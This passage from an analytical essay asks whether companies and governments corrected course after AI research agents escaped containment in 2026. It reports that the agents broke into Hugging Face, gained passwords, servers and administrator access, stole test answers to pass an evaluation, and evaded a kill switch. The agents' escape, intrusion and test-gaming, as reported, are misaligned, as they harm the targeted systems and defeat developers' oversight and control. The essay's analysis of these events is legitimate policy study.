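| AI Kill Switch Act introduced | July 23 | 2 | Only if Congress passes it |
| First pause announced | August 18 | 28 | No |
| Second pause begins | September 20 | 61 | No |
| California serves its subpoena | September 30 | 71 | Yes, but it only requires information |
| California sues | November 16 | 118 | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles |
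| New containment and review rules | November 18 | 120 | No |
| Altman and Brockman propose limits | November 30 | 132 | No |

By early December, the United States apparently still had no binding federal framework for the most capable AI models. The FTC was using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, and California was relying on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was still urging governments to build the foundations of such a framework, including public institutions that could test models before release. In another policy statement, OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

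Officials can use general laws immediately, even against dangers that no legislator foresaw. But these laws mostly allow officials to punish a company after something has gone wrong. A court can rule that OpenAI's safeguards in July were inadequate without deciding what safeguards a more capable model will need next year, or whether the company should train it at all.

The lack of a new federal law after four and a half months is weak evidence that Congress will never act, since even the drug law of 1962, which passed unusually fast, took longer. Supporters of AI regulation now have a bill and a recent incident, two of the conditions that have helped reforms pass. They lack visible victims, because the loss of five datasets hurt few people.

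### Governments facing other dangers

On June 12, 2026, a month before the break-in, the US government issued a binding directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The directive required no new act of Congress, and it showed that the government could restrict an AI company within days.

The directive also addressed a different danger. Keeping a model away from foreigners may reduce misuse or protect a national advantage, but it does nothing about a system that misbehaves inside the company that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an American company's research environment, supervised by its own staff. People who worried that officials would react more readily to threats from hostile users than to misalignment can fairly cite the directive as an example.

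The reverse may be true of the armed forces, which have strong reasons to take an accident seriously but little reason to discuss it. In September 2026, news reports described a near miss between the US military and a Chinese vessel. An error at sea between two nuclear powers could do far more damage than the theft of test answers. Yet military records are mostly secret, so outsiders will struggle to check whether commanders have found and fixed the cause of a near miss. The lawsuits and consumer protection inquiries that put pressure on OpenAI target companies, so they can't substitute for outside scrutiny of the military. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their analysis, so their reasons for optimism don't apply to such cases.

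In 2026 the European Union amended its binding AI rules, tightening one and delaying others. The amendment to the AI Act took effect on July 27, six days after OpenAI's admission. It banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, with the ban applying from December 2. It also postponed the duties of companies whose AI systems count as high-risk. Some of those duties were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027, while others will start in August 2028.

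European legislators had been working on the amendment for months before the break-in, so it was not a response to it. The postponed duties mainly concern the use of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and would probably not have stopped a developer's research models from attacking anyone. The delay is still relevant to course-correction because it happened after the law had passed. A forecaster who counts a measure as a success once legislators vote for it will overestimate how much protection people have. The ban suggests that governments find it easier to act against a harm when its victims are obvious and no major company needs to cause it.

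### A proposal for shared limits

A weakness of OpenAI's pauses was that its rivals could keep going. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

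An agreement like this could solve the problem that undermined Shah's argument about self-interest, which is that a company may gain little safety by holding back alone. If all the leading companies stopped at the same point, none would fall behind the others by being careful.

The proposal would not end the race, though. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also observe that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which is a reason to expect governments to resist limits that their rivals might evade. An agreement would also need ways to verify that companies were complying and to deal with any company that refused to join.

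It would also need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested one based on how accurately a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's results on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. A company might stay under the limit on predicting text while making its models much better at carrying out long tasks. The quick reply from a major competitor was an encouraging start, but by December 5 the limits were still only a proposal.

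### How optimists and pessimists can read this record

An optimist can point out that the danger appeared early and did little damage. Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes and let outsiders examine some of the evidence. It also interrupted valuable work twice and shelved a model. State and federal officials were investigating within months, and a competitor was discussing shared limits by December. Each failure also led to a specific change: unmonitored tests led to wider monitoring, and a failed kill switch led to a faster one. This looks much like the learning from small failures that Shah expected.

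A pessimist can reply that OpenAI chose nearly all of these measures itself and could reverse them. One pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, and between them OpenAI released the most dangerous model it had ever rated. The first round of fixes did not prevent a second escape. Other developers had similar problems. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. OpenAI says in its defense that every major developer faces this challenge, but a pessimist can take that as further evidence that none of them has solved it.

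On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

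The employees' fears could be evidence for or against institutional course-correction. Staff are as well placed as anyone to recognize a danger, and they can press their managers to act, as Morton Thiokol's engineers did without success before the Challenger launch. But the employees' fears also suggest that months of new safeguards had not reassured the people who know those safeguards best. The anonymous employees may be unrepresentative, since people comfortable with their work have less reason to talk to a reporter.

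How much these events should change anyone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that AI companies can correct themselves. She thinks a capable company is 90% likely to pause after such an incident and an incapable one 60% likely, because a short pause does less damage than a scandal. OpenAI's first pause should then raise her confidence to 60%. If she thinks a second escape soon afterward was 20% likely at a capable company and 40% likely at an incapable one, her confidence should fall to about 43%. Another reader might expect even a very good company to need several attempts, and would lower their confidence less. With numbers like these, an optimist and a pessimist can both reasonably keep much the same opinion as before.

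The break-in is clearer as evidence about AI itself. David, who doubts in the first section that the danger will arise, would have to take into account that hundreds of agents worked together for days toward a goal no human had given them. He could answer that they were only trying to pass a test, which is far from wanting power. Still, they acquired passwords, servers and administrator access because these were useful, as arguments about power-seeking predict.

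### Whether anyone changed their estimate

The most direct test would be whether forecasters raised or lowered their risk estimates after these events. No named forecaster or researcher appears to have published a new estimate of existential risk and attributed the change to the break-in or the response to it. No pollster appears to have asked the public the same question about AI risk both shortly before July 2026 and afterward.

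Some people did change what they said or did. Siddiqui mentions resignations at OpenAI and widely shared warnings from former researchers. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". None of this shows how much anyone's estimate of AI risk changed, or whether any change was due to the agents' actions or to how people responded.

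OpenAI's deactivation of its research model resembles an event in one of the 2023 study's questions, in which developers disable an expensive system that has shown power-seeking behavior. Most of the skeptics and the typical concerned participant expected such an event to make them more worried. The researchers could now ask them whether OpenAI's deactivation did.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better placed to measure a change. Its ninth wave closed two days before the directive on Anthropic's models and six weeks before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. If the organizers asked the same people the same questions about catastrophe and government restrictions again, they would have the missing before-and-after comparison. Panelists who expected more government action but also more risk than before would probably have learned something about AI. Those who expected the same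 harm from AI agents but trusted companies less to contain them would have changed their minds about course-correction.
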